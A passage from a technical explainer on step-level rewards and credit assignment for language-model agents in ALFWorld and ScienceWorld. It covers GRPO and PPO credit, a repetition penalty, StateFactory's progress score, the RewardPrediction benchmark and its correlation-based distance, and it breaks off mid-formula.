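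GRPO, a common training method, can reinforce useless actions because it gives every action in an attempt the same credit. It runs several attempts at one task and compares each final reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so before rescaling, every action in the six failures gets a credit of −0.25 and every action in the two successes gets +0.75, including a pointless second look at a desk.

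The same look action receives a credit of −0.25 in an attempt that failed. If it happens once in every attempt, the credits add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. Outcome-only training can therefore reduce a wasteful action only if it is more common in failures than in successes.

PPO, another common method, tries to give each action its own credit. It trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the agent's chance of success from its current position. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the credit for action a in state s is

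A(s, a) = E[V(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the chance of success before the action and V(s′) the chance after it. If the action changes nothing, the two values differ mainly because the agent has one step fewer left. Early in an attempt that difference is close to zero, so even a perfect critic would barely discourage the action.

Real critics are also too imprecise to detect such small differences. Gao and colleagues tried pairs of alternative actions from the same point in an ALFWorld task and compared the critic's rankings with the outcomes. Of 195 pairs with different outcomes, the critic ranked 57% correctly, little better than chance. It did much better on the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, ranking 11 of them correctly. A critic like this can help train an agent to avoid fatal mistakes, but it gives little useful feedback about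 idle steps.

Many of the looping agents in the previous section were only prompted, never trained in the simulator, so outcome-only training can't be the original source of the problem. Outcome-only rewards better explain why the problem persists after reinforcement learning. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) attributes the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Its small models kept exploring ALFWorld for about 50 steps without finishing the harder tasks, until the researchers added partial credit and penalties for loops.

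### A price for seeing the same text twice

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tested a penalty for repetition. During each attempt, the training software keeps a list of every different observation. If the next observation exactly matches one on the list, the agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success. For example, completing a task with eight duplicates earns 1 − 8/40 = 0.8.

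They also tried a penalty of 1/100, which made no difference, and one of 1/10, which made training unstable, perhaps because ten duplicates would cancel out a success.

The first rejected command in an attempt carries no penalty, because "Nothing happens." isn't on the list yet. Every later rejection returns the same text and is penalized 1/40, even if the command is completely different. In the hand towel attempt, the penalty would have applied to the failed `take` but not to the failed `clean`.

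This depends on the fact that in ALFWorld, all failed commands return the same text and none of them changes the world. ScienceWorld's replies to failed commands vary, so an agent there could make several different mistakes without penalty. Dupty and colleagues did not test on ScienceWorld.

Because the rule compares observations and not commands, it handles some difficult cases well. It penalizes repeatedly opening and closing a fridge, since the same texts come back. It does not penalize returning to an armchair with a second remote control, because the first remote is now there and the description has changed. But the rule wrongly penalizes an agent for the second visit if it checked an empty sink during its search and later returns to wash a dirty mug. It also fails to penalize an agent that already holds the CD and opens every remaining drawer, as long as each one produces new text.

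The researchers prove two results about what the penalty measures. If an attempt produces L observations and D of them are duplicates, the agent has seen L − D different observations and its total penalty is D/40. They use this to bound the entropy H, which measures how widely and evenly the attempt is spread over different observations:

log L − ((D + 1)/L) · log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D)

A full 50-step attempt has 51 observations, including the opening one. With 10 duplicates, H is between 3.41 and 3.71, and with 30 it is between 1.84 and 3.04. The other result is that, at any single step, a new observation always raises H and repeating an already common one never does. Both results concern the variety of observations. An agent can read a lot of new text without getting closer to finishing its task, and only the reward for success discourages that.

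### Two agents, one difference

Dupty and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty by training two agents with PPO, one with the penalty and one without. Both started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the same settings, random seed and training games. After 100 training steps, each agent played the same 128 episodes in rooms seen during training and 128 in unseen rooms.

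| Measure | Seen, no penalty | Seen, penalty | Unseen, no penalty | Unseen, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Duplicate observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Different places visited | 4.68 | 6.17 | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Attempts that found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
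| Admissible actions | 68.0% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Rejections after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

In one unseen room, both agents had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and both picked up the mug on their third step. The agent trained with the penalty finished on step 8. The other agent kept trying to go to where it already was. It received "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the mug.

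An agent that succeeds more often also finishes sooner, which leaves it less time to repeat itself, but the training records suggest that this isn't the main reason the penalty reduced duplicates. After 50 training steps, duplicates made up 51.5% of observations with the penalty and 66.1% without it, yet both agents were completing about 21% of their training tasks, and a gap in success opened only later.

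The experiment's weakness is that it used only one training run per setting. Gao and colleagues trained three PPO agents that differed only in random seed, and the agents' success rates on ALFWorld ranged from 52.2% to 70.1%. That spread is nearly as wide as this experiment's 18.7-point gain in seen rooms, so some of the gain could be luck. The fall in repetition is more convincing because the penalty directly targets repetition and the fall appeared early in training.

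The experiment also gives evidence about the other causes. At every step, the prompt listed all the admissible actions and told the agent to choose one. About 32% of the actions chosen by the agent without the penalty were still not on the list. These rejected commands therefore seem to come more from failing to use the list than from not knowing which commands were possible.

Outcome-only training without the penalty also reduced duplicates, but slowly, from 69.6% of observations around training step 25 to 56.9% around step 100.

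### In trained agents, most waste is repetition

Dupty and colleagues also trained an agent with the penalty for 300 steps and compared it with one trained by GiGPO, a method related to GRPO. In ALFWorld, 4.08% of the GiGPO agent's actions were invalid and 45.31% were repetitive, meaning that either the action or the resulting observation had already occurred in the attempt. A well-trained agent can therefore send few invalid commands and still repeat itself often. The agent trained with the penalty had 2.79% invalid and 11.53% repetitive actions. Because the two agents also differ in training method, this comparison is weaker evidence of the penalty's effect than the controlled one.

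A second set of measurements found less repetition and shorter episodes for the same method. In 128 episodes in seen rooms, the GiGPO agent averaged 14.7 steps, compared with 32.27 in the first set, and 16.7% of its observations were duplicates. The repetition figures differ partly because the second set counts only repeated observations, while the first also counts repeated actions. That doesn't explain why episodes were more than twice as long in the first set. The researchers say they retrained GiGPO for both analyses, but they don't give a reason for the difference in length.

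In the second set, the agent completed 89.1% of its tasks and its failures ran to the 50-step limit, so its successes must have taken about 10 steps each. If successes were equally quick in the first set, the average of 32.27 steps would mean that the agent completed only about 45% of its tasks. The study doesn't include an explanation for this difference, but the first set may come from a different checkpoint or a different way of sampling actions.

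Repetition is far more common than rejection in both sets, so that conclusion holds whichever set is right. In the second set, 98.0% of the GiGPO agent's actions were admissible, compared with 97.4% for the agent trained with the penalty. The penalty therefore didn't make the fully trained agent better at recognizing which actions are possible. It mainly made the agent less likely to retry rejected commands. About half of the GiGPO agent's rejected commands exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same attempt, compared with about a quarter for the other agent.

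The GiGPO agent's repetition was also concentrated in a few attempts. Only 14 of its 128 attempts failed, but they contained roughly four-fifths of all the duplicate observations. Duplicates made up 72% of observations in the failed attempts, which implies about 10% in the successful ones. The agent usually wastes little of an attempt but occasionally gets completely stuck, a pattern that the 16.7% average doesn't show.

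Stopping an agent from repeating itself doesn't always help it succeed. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had been repeating. The share of CodeGym tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model probably got into many of its loops because it couldn't find a better action.

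The ALFWorld agent trained with the penalty behaved similarly. In its failed attempts, it kept exploring until it ran out of steps, and only 27% of its observations were duplicates.

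## How can a model score progress after every step?

Unlike a repetition penalty, a step score can take the goal into account. The score can come from the simulator, from playing out the rest of the attempt many times, from a model trained on ranked examples, or from a language model that reads the log. StateFactory, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, instead compares structured descriptions of the world and the goal.

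### How close, and how much closer?

"Step-level reward" can mean either of two numbers. One is how close the task is to completion after step t, written Φₜ here, with 0 for no progress and 1 for a finished task. The other is how much the last action helped, which is the difference between successive scores:

Δₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

Suppose Φ is 0.4 once the agent has picked up the CD. If it then switches on a desk lamp, Φ stays at 0.4 and Δ is 0. An irrelevant action should always leave closeness unchanged and have a gain of about zero, while a harmful action should have a negative gain. If a model outputs 0.4 after the agent switches on the lamp, that number is correct as a measure of closeness but far too high as a measure of gain.

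Rewarding an agent with Φ itself at every step, instead of the gain in Φ, can ruin training. The agent would get 4.0 for ten idle steps with the CD in its hand, which is more than it gets for finishing. Rewarding gains avoids this problem because the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the total is the final Φ minus the initial Φ, whatever route the agent took.

That cancelling also means idle steps carry no penalty. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, add a small penalty by using γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ with γ = 0.99. An idle step at Φ = 0.4 then earns −0.004. At Φ = 0 it still earns zero, so an agent that has made no progress can idle without penalty. When Shen and colleagues use gains to choose actions, they subtract a separate penalty for repetition.

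Zhao and colleagues distinguish two meanings of closeness to the goal, the progress an agent has already made and its chance of eventual success. An agent that holds a hot potato with one step left has done most of its task, but it will certainly fail because it needs two more steps to walk to the table and put the potato down. An idle step can affect only the chance of success, which is also what PPO's critic estimates. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on both the chance of success and its change from one step to the next.

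### Scores from inside the simulator

ScienceWorld's subgoal score measures how close the agent is to finishing the task, but necessary steps can leave it unchanged, as in the water-boiling run. In another run, from Shen and colleagues, the agent has to put a living thing in a yellow box. The score reaches 0.75 when the agent picks up a baby wolf, then stays there for the next five commands as the agent moves through the kitchen and the hallway toward the box. It rises to 0.83 when the agent enters the living room, where the box is.

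Some researchers discard this partial credit. *State2State* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a perfect ScienceWorld score and 0 for anything less, which makes ScienceWorld's rewards as sparse as ALFWorld's.

ALFWorld has no subgoal score, but software with access to its full state can compute one. Zhao and colleagues use a planner that finds a sequence of commands from the current state to the goal. If L is the number of commands left and L₀ the number at the start, then

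Φ = 1 − L / L₀

For the task "put a hot potato in diningtable", a plan might take six commands: go to the countertop, take the potato, go to the microwave, heat the potato, go to the dining table and put the potato down. Once the agent has taken the potato, four commands remain and Φ is 0.33. Walking to the microwave raises Φ to 0.50. Walking to a drawer instead leaves it at 0.33, because four commands still remain. If the agent goes from the microwave to a drawer before heating the potato, Φ falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

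This score separates the necessary walk from the irrelevant one, which many other scores fail to do. It measures the distance left to the goal rather than the progress made. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 pairs of situations by hand and agreed with the planner's ordering of every pair. Like a labeler who can see the simulator's full state, the planner gives no credit for searching an empty drawer.

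A simpler option is to score the share of the goal's preconditions that currently hold. In *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024), a language model reads the task description and writes Python functions that check these preconditions, and a person reviews the code once. If the code checks only whether the potato is hot and whether it is on the table, walking to the microwave does not raise the score.

### Playing out the rest of the attempt

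Without subgoals, a researcher can still estimate a step's value by letting an agent continue from that point several times and counting the successes. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, did this in ALFWorld with a fixed agent and N = 5 continuations per step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) = (1/N) Σ outcomeᵢ

Each outcome is 1 or 0, so three successes out of five give a score of 0.6. The final step of an attempt is scored by its actual outcome. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) applies the same calculation to short groups of actions. In its ALFWorld example, two of three continuations succeed, giving a score of 0.67.

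These averages estimate the chance of success, so they score a fruitless search differently than a planner does. Suppose a CD is in one of five drawers, and the agent has time to check three of them in random order. Its chance of finding the CD is 0.60. If the first drawer is empty, the agent can still check two of the remaining four, so its chance falls to 0.50. If it instead spends the time for one check on the desk lamp, it can still check two drawers, but out of five, so its chance falls to 0.40. The averages correctly rank the empty drawer above the lamp, whereas a planner that knows where the CD is would give both a gain of zero.

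Five continuations per step are far too few to detect a difference between average scores of 0.50 and 0.40. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.31, three times the difference itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 200 continuations per step. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only for large drops. In ALFWorld, they count an action as a mistake if its score is more than 0.5 below that of an expert's action at the same point and the attempt also ends worse. Opening an irrelevant drawer would rarely count as a mistake under this rule.

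Xi and colleagues describe another way to turn continuations into labels, which gives a step the label 1 if any continuation succeeds. This almost completely hides small drops in the chance of success. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves a 30% chance of success gets the label 1 99.7% of the time, and a step that leaves a 20% chance gets it 97% of the time.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* estimates that step-by-step scoring in ALFWorld takes about 750,000 model calls, while scoring groups of actions takes about 200,000. The simulator must also be able to return to an earlier point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that this is impossible when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. It instead derives step scores from an agent trained by reinforcement learning and that agent's reference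 policy, without training a separate reward model.

*AgentRM* (2025) runs a tree search over attempts in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a shopping simulator, estimates the value of each state, and drops states that the search visited too rarely. It then trains a language model to predict the remaining values, minimising the squared error. The trained model can score a new step without any continuations, but its targets depend on how well the searching agent plays, because a stronger agent would succeed from some states where a weaker one fails.

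### Training a model to rank trajectories

It is often easier to decide which of two attempts is further along than to give each a number. A ranking model learns from such comparisons. It reads a goal and a trajectory and outputs a score r, and training minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the better trajectory, r_l is the score of the worse one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the gap between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the better one ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the worse one ahead by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Most of the pressure therefore falls on pairs that the model gets wrong or can barely separate.

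Shen and colleagues trained models of this kind from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. They trained each model on 35,000 pairs from one simulator, and a further model on all 175,000 pairs from five simulators. The input was the goal followed by every action and observation so far. The models scored each partial trajectory without using the score from the previous step.

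The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 1,005 and 1,003 give the same loss as 5 and 3, so no particular score means the task is finished. Shen and colleagues describe an extra term that keeps the scores centred, but the output still isn't the percentage of the task completed.

The loss also can't teach the model from a single labelled pair that two trajectories are equally far along, because it always falls as the gap between their scores widens. The model needs to learn this about a trajectory before and after an irrelevant step.

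Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, included irrelevant steps in training. Their model, called a critic, outputs a cost, so lower is better. They took part of a plan for an everyday task, such as cooking a dish, and made three altered versions of it:

- one with the correct next steps added, which should cost less than the original;
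- one with steps from an unrelated task added, which should cost more;
- one with its own steps in random order, which should also cost more.

The training loss penalizes the critic unless it assigns the worse version a cost at least 1 higher than the better one. This teaches the critic to notice irrelevant steps, but also to treat them as undoing progress. Opening an unrelated drawer should leave the task as close to completion as before, yet a critic that fits this objective perfectly will raise the cost. Its output therefore reflects both how close the task is to completion and how well the attempt has avoided irrelevant steps.

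To test the critic, the researchers added irrelevant steps to the end of completed plans and checked whether the critic assigned the lowest cost at the moment of completion. It did so for 96.9% of plans extracted from videos, but for only 50.0% of plans from an outside collection. Steps from an unrelated task should also be easier to recognise than most wasted steps in ALFWorld, where the irrelevant drawer is in the same kitchen as the potato and the agent may have opened a similar one for good reason shortly before.

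### Asking a language model for a number

An LLM judge needs no training to score progress. After every step, Shen and colleagues give a language model the task description and all actions and observations so far, and ask it to rate progress as an integer from 0 to 100. One version of the prompt tells the model to analyse the history first, while another tells it to answer immediately from intuition, without analysis. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0.01, which makes the output nearly deterministic.

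Low temperature doesn't make the scores consistent from step to step, because each request contains a longer history than the last. A judge might give 40 when the agent picks up the potato and 45 after it opens a drawer, because the log now shows more activity. Either score is a reasonable estimate of how close the agent is to finishing the task, but the 5-point gain doesn't reflect real progress. Shen and colleagues describe the scores as discrete and volatile. They also tried a judge that keeps a running summary of the world, which gives it a stable reference.

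Zhao and colleagues ask for easier judgments. In one prompt, the model reads two situations from the same task and chooses the one with more progress. In another, it places a single situation on a ladder of milestones. A language model builds the ladder in advance from the task description and one successful run, with 4 to 10 intermediate rungs, and the ladder then stays fixed. For a task with a cup, the first rungs are:

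| Milestone | Φ |
|---|---|
| Not started | 0 |
| The cup is visible | 0.10 |
| The agent has picked up the cup | 0.25 |
| The agent has reached the sink with the cup | 0.40 |

After each step, a judge can rate the agent's progress on a scale built from a successful run of the task. If the agent opens a drawer on the way to the sink and the judge picks the same level as before, the gain is zero. Walking to the sink earns 0.15. The drawback is that every new task needs a successful run before its scale can be built.

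Other judges rate the last action rather than the state of the task. In the ALFWorld prompt from *RLAnything* (2026), a language model is given what the agent saw, what it chose and what happened next, and is instructed to give a 1 only if the action was appropriate for the goal, among other conditions. Looking in a plausible drawer could earn a 1 even if the drawer is empty. This kind of judge is therefore better suited to scoring sensible searches, but its scores don't measure how close the agent is to finishing the task, and adding them up would reward long attempts.

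### How StateFactory computes a score

StateFactory uses a language model to keep track of the world and the goal, and leaves the scoring to a fixed formula. After each step, Shen and colleagues give gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, three prompts in turn:

1. **Extract the state.** The model lists the objects in the latest observation that matter to the task, with attributes such as location or temperature. It has to cite the phrase in the observation that supports each entry, and it may not copy anything from the goal. If an object is out of sight, the model keeps its last known attributes.
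2. **Filter the state.** The model merges the new entries with the old ones, replaces outdated facts and leaves out anything whose relevance is uncertain.
3. **Interpret the goal.** The model rewrites the task as objects with attributes, in the same form as the state. For the potato task, this could be a potato with the temperature "The potato is hot" and the location "The potato is on the dining table".

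The goal stays almost fixed after the first step. The model can replace a general entry with a specific one, such as changing "potato" to "potato 1" when the agent sees it. If the task says to do A and then B, the model can also add B once A is done.

The formula uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each text into a vector of 384 numbers. The similarity of two texts, sim, is close to 1 when their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

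For each goal object k and each object i in the state, the formula first pairs up attributes. Names may differ, so a goal attribute called "location" can pair with a state attribute called "position" if that is the closest name available. It then averages the similarity of the paired values:

ψ(k, i) = mean of sim(goal value, state value) over the attributes of k

It multiplies this by the similarity of the two objects' names, and keeps the best match in the state:

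rₖ = maxᵢ [ sim(nameₖ, nameᵢ) × ψ(k, i) ]

The final score is the average of rₖ over all goal objects. Because rₖ multiplies the name match by the attribute match, it is low if either is low. If the goal is a hot potato on the dining table, a cold potato on the counter scores low because its attributes are wrong, and a hot mug on the dining table scores low because its name is wrong.

The formula allows two goal objects to match the same state object. In a task that requires two CDs in a safe, the first CD could count for both goal entries and push the score close to 1 before the second CD is in the safe. Different names, such as "cd 1" and "cd 2", would help only if the embedding model gives them clearly different embeddings.

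### A hot potato, with invented numbers

The similarity values below are invented to show the arithmetic. The task is "put a hot potato in diningtable". The goal has one object, so the score is that object's highest similarity value.

| Latest event | Best match | Name | Temperature | Location | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the room but no potato | dining table | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | – |
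| It finds and takes a cold potato | potato 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.26 |
| It walks to the microwave | potato 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| It heats the potato | potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.35 |
| It goes to a drawer and opens it | potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| It walks to the dining table | potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| It puts the potato down | potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

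Before the agent finds the potato, the dining table is the best match, but its score is low. Its name only slightly resembles "potato" (0.30), and its attributes average (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30, so the score is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

Once the potato is hot and in the agent's hand, its name and temperature match the goal exactly but its location doesn't, so the score is 1.00 × (1.00 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70. The location gets 0.40 because "The potato is in the agent's hand" and "The potato is on the dining table" share several words and a topic. For the same reason, the cold potato gets 0.30 for temperature even though the state records no temperature for it.

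Opening the drawer changes nothing in the potato's entry, so the score stays at 0.70.

### Why the drawer and the microwave both earn zero

Several parts of the design keep the score steady after an irrelevant action. The prompts instruct the model to leave the drawer out of the state and keep the potato in it, even though the latest observation mentions only the drawer. If the model lists the drawer anyway, the score won't change, because the drawer is a much worse match than the potato. Extra objects also don't lower the score, because it is averaged over goal objects only.

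This protection is weaker early in an attempt, because almost any resemblance can raise a score as low as 0.09. For example, the agent might pass a tomato on the dining table, and the model might add it to the state. If the tomato's name similarity and attribute average were both 0.60 (invented values), the score would rise from 0.09 to 0.36 without any progress on the task.

Walking to the microwave adds nothing to the score because the goal doesn't mention a microwave. Shen and colleagues prompt the model to include in the goal only conditions that must hold at the moment of success, and to leave out any prerequisite it has inferred. The potato is as cold at the microwave as it was at the counter, so the agent receives the credit for both steps when it heats the potato. The gain alone therefore doesn't distinguish the necessary walk from a detour to a drawer.

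The rule makes sense because a model that adds its own prerequisites will sometimes add wrong ones. In the ScienceWorld run with the broken stove, if the goal had included "the stove is on," the agent would have scored lower for going to the foundry instead. Zhao and colleagues' ladder includes credit for reaching the sink, but its milestones come from a successful run.

A sensible search that finds nothing also earns zero, because the score doesn't reflect the places that the agent has ruled out.

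The score sometimes changes when the formula suggests it should stay flat. Shen and colleagues include a trace of an agent that has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent sees the CD on desk 2 in its first step, which earns +0.29. Later it turns on the lamp at desk 1, for +0.22, and walks back to desk 2, for +0.31. Taking the CD then earns only +0.12. The walk back was necessary, but the formula gives no obvious reason for it to earn the largest gain among the steps shown, since the CD hadn't moved and the trace lists the goal as unchanged. The language model rewrites the state after every step, so it may have described the same CD in words closer to the goal.

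Rewriting the goal can have a similar effect. When "potato" in the goal becomes "potato 1", the name similarity may rise from, say, 0.90 to 1.00, which raises the score even though the potato hasn't moved.

The score can also miss real changes. Embedding models tend to rate sentences about the same subject as similar even if they contradict each other. One model that Shen and colleagues tried rated "The tissuebox 1 is examined" closer to "The tissuebox 1 is on sidetable 1" than to its own paraphrase. If "The potato is cold" scores 0.80 against "The potato is hot", an agent that puts its hot potato in the fridge loses little of its score.

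The rule that keeps unseen objects unchanged suits ALFWorld, because a potato stays where the agent left it. In ScienceWorld, ice can melt while the agent is in another room, and StateFactory keeps describing it as ice until the agent returns and looks.

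## How are step scores checked against labelled good and bad trajectories?

In March 2026, Shen and colleagues released StateFactory and RewardPrediction, a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories in which every step has a label between 0 and 1 for how close the task is to completion. After each step, a reward predictor uses the goal and the trajectory so far to produce its own score. A formula based on correlation then compares these scores with the labels.

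The trajectories form 1,227 pairs. Each pair contains two attempts at the same task, a positive one that solves it and a negative one made of random actions. Of these pairs, 336 come from ALFWorld and 191 from ScienceWorld. The rest come from an online shopping simulator (300), a block-stacking puzzle (250) and TextWorld (150), the text-game engine that ALFWorld runs on.

### Building the pairs

The ALFWorld tasks are a random sample of about a tenth of the simulator's training tasks, with 56 from each of the six task types. The ScienceWorld tasks come from its test set. Shen and colleagues left out some, such as growing fruit, because the simulator's built-in expert couldn't reliably finish them.

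Each positive trajectory starts as an expert's solution. If the solution has T steps, step t gets the label t/T, so a six-step solution has the labels 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The researchers then insert up to three random steps, scattered between the beginning and the end. These steps keep the simulator's reward, which in ALFWorld is 0 before the task is done and 1 afterwards.

The negative trajectory comes from a random policy, which picks from all admissible actions at every step. Its labels are all supposed to be 0, but a random policy can make progress by luck, which would make those labels wrong. The researchers therefore discard any random attempt that matches part of an expert's solution.

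Pairing a good and a bad attempt at the same goal keeps a predictor from doing well by relying on irrelevant cues. The wording of the goal can't distinguish the two attempts, and their length rarely can, because they are equally long in eight of the nine pairs that Shen and colleagues print. Most importantly, the bad attempts show whether a predictor's score simply rises with time.

The random steps at the ends are meant to weaken the link between a step's position and its label. With this padding, the first step may achieve nothing, and the task may be finished before the last step. But three steps are too few to make much difference. Suppose an expert solves a task in six steps and the attempt then continues with three random ones. A predictor that only counts steps will still have a correlation of 0.94 with that attempt's labels, so the negative trajectory is needed to detect it.

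### A hot potato and a walk around the kitchen

The task in this ALFWorld pair is "put a hot potato in diningtable", as in the previous section's worked example of StateFactory's formula.

| Step | Positive trajectory | Label | Negative trajectory | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `go to countertop 3`, where there is a potato | 0.17 | `go to stoveburner 1` | 0 |
| 1 | `take potato 1` | 0.33 | `go to cabinet 7` | 0 |
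| 2 | `go to microwave 1` | 0.50 | `go to drawer 6` | 0 |
| 3 | `heat potato 1` | 0.67 | `open drawer 6`, which is empty | 0 |
| 4 | `go to diningtable 1` | 0.83 | `go to cabinet 8` | 0 |
| 5 | `move potato 1`, onto the table | 1.00 | `open cabinet 8`, which is empty | 0 |
| 6 | `go to toaster 1`, a random extra step | 1.00 | `go to toaster 1` | 0 |

Both attempts end with the same command and the same reply, that there is nothing on the toaster, but one of these steps is labelled 1 and the other 0. A predictor that uses only the latest observation has to give them the same score. To score them differently, a predictor needs to keep track of whether there is a hot potato on the dining table, since only one of the two kitchens has one there.

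Up to step 5, the positive labels match the planner's scores from the previous section, because the expert takes the shortest route. StateFactory's formula gives no credit for the walk to the microwave, so its scores can't match these labels exactly, even if StateFactory tracks every object correctly.

The expert also walks straight to the potato. Opening drawer 6 and cabinet 8 could be part of a sensible search, but in this pair it happens only in the random attempt.

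### A wolf, a yellow box and some air

In the ScienceWorld pair, the agent has to find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. The middle column shows the labels the t/T rule would have given the positive trajectory.

| Step | Positive trajectory | Label | t/T | Negative trajectory | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look around the foundry | 0 | 0.08 | Look at a door (error message) | 0 |
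| 1 | Open the door to the outside | 0.08 | 0.15 | Connect an orange to the outside | 0 |
| 2 | Go outside | 0.17 | 0.23 | Connect air to the foundry | 0 |
| 3 | Look around and see a baby wolf | 0.17 | 0.31 | Connect air to a steel table | 0 |
| 4 | Focus on the wolf | 0.67 | 0.38 | Open a door | 0.08 |
| 5 | Pick up the wolf | 0.75 | 0.46 | Disconnect the orange | 0.08 |
| 6 | Open the door to the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.54 | Connect a drain to the foundry | 0.08 |
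| 7 | Go to the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 | Connect the agent to its inventory | 0.08 |
| 8 | Open the door to the hallway | 0.75 | 0.69 | Connect a sink to the blast furnace | 0.08 |
| 9 | Go to the hallway | 0.75 | 0.77 | Look at the outside | 0.08 |
| 10 | Open the door to the living room | 0.75 | 0.85 | Mix a door | 0.08 |
| 11 | Go to the living room | 0.83 | 0.92 | Look in the steel table | 0.08 |
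| 12 | Move the wolf to the yellow box | 1.00 | 1.00 | Mix the agent | 0.08 |

The negative trajectory is clearly not a serious attempt. ScienceWorld still carries out most of its commands, and returns a message confirming that a terminal on the air is now connected to a terminal on the foundry.

The labels don't follow the scheme that Shen and colleagues describe. The positive trajectory's labels are ScienceWorld's own subgoal scores, which give half of the total credit when the agent focuses on the wolf. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The availability of partial credit in ScienceWorld doesn't account for it alone, because the shopping simulator also provides partial credit and the printed shopping examples follow t/T.

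Because the actual labels differ from the stated scheme, a predictor that reproduced the scheme perfectly on this pair, with t/T for the positive trajectory and 0 for the negative one, would have a correlation of 0.95 with those labels instead of 1.

After the change, the two simulators also count progress differently. Carrying the wolf to the hallway in ScienceWorld earns nothing, while carrying the potato to the table in ALFWorld earns 0.17. A predictor that gives no credit for walking therefore loses accuracy in ALFWorld and gains some in ScienceWorld.

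The negative trajectory also departs from the scheme, because opening a door scores 0.08. The paper's main description sets all negative labels to 0, but a more detailed passage states only that none of them equals 1. The same step shows a small failure of the filter, since the random policy's `open door` gets the same reply, "The door is now open", and the same score of 0.08 as the expert's `open door to outside`. The filter probably let it through because the two commands are worded differently.

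The researchers replace ScienceWorld's score of −100 for focusing on the wrong object with 0, so the labels don't distinguish an agent that has made its task impossible from one that hasn't started.

### Turning two lists of numbers into a distance

Shen and colleagues compare the predicted scores p with the labels y using

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation:

ρ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

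Here p̄ and ȳ are the averages of the scores and the labels. The correlation is positive if scores tend to be above their average on the same steps as the labels are above theirs. Lower distances are better:

| D | ρ | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The scores are the labels, possibly rescaled and shifted |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A moderate relationship |
| 0.707 | 0 | No straight-line relationship |
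| 1 | −1 | The scores are exactly upside down |

Because the correlation is ρ = 1 − 2D², an uninformative predictor should have a D near 0.707, and one with a higher D does worse than that. Equal reductions in D also don't raise the correlation equally. Lowering D from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the correlation from 0.68 to 0.92, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0 raises the correlation only to 1.

A predictor can have a distance of 0 and still give wrong scores. For example, a predictor that outputs 0.6 plus a tenth of the true label gives 0.60 to a random walk around the kitchen and 0.70 to a finished task, yet its distance is 0. These scores would be fine for choosing between actions but misleading for deciding whether to stop. Because the distance is unaffected by such changes in offset and scale, it can also be used to evaluate ranking models, whose outputs have no fixed scale.

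### Where the formula comes from

The distance is a simplified version of the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC to compare reward functions without training an agent on each one, because training is slow and can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. The comparison is difficult because two reward functions can look very different and still make the same behaviour optimal. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of the state.

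Full EPIC ignores all of these differences. Before computing the correlation, it replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

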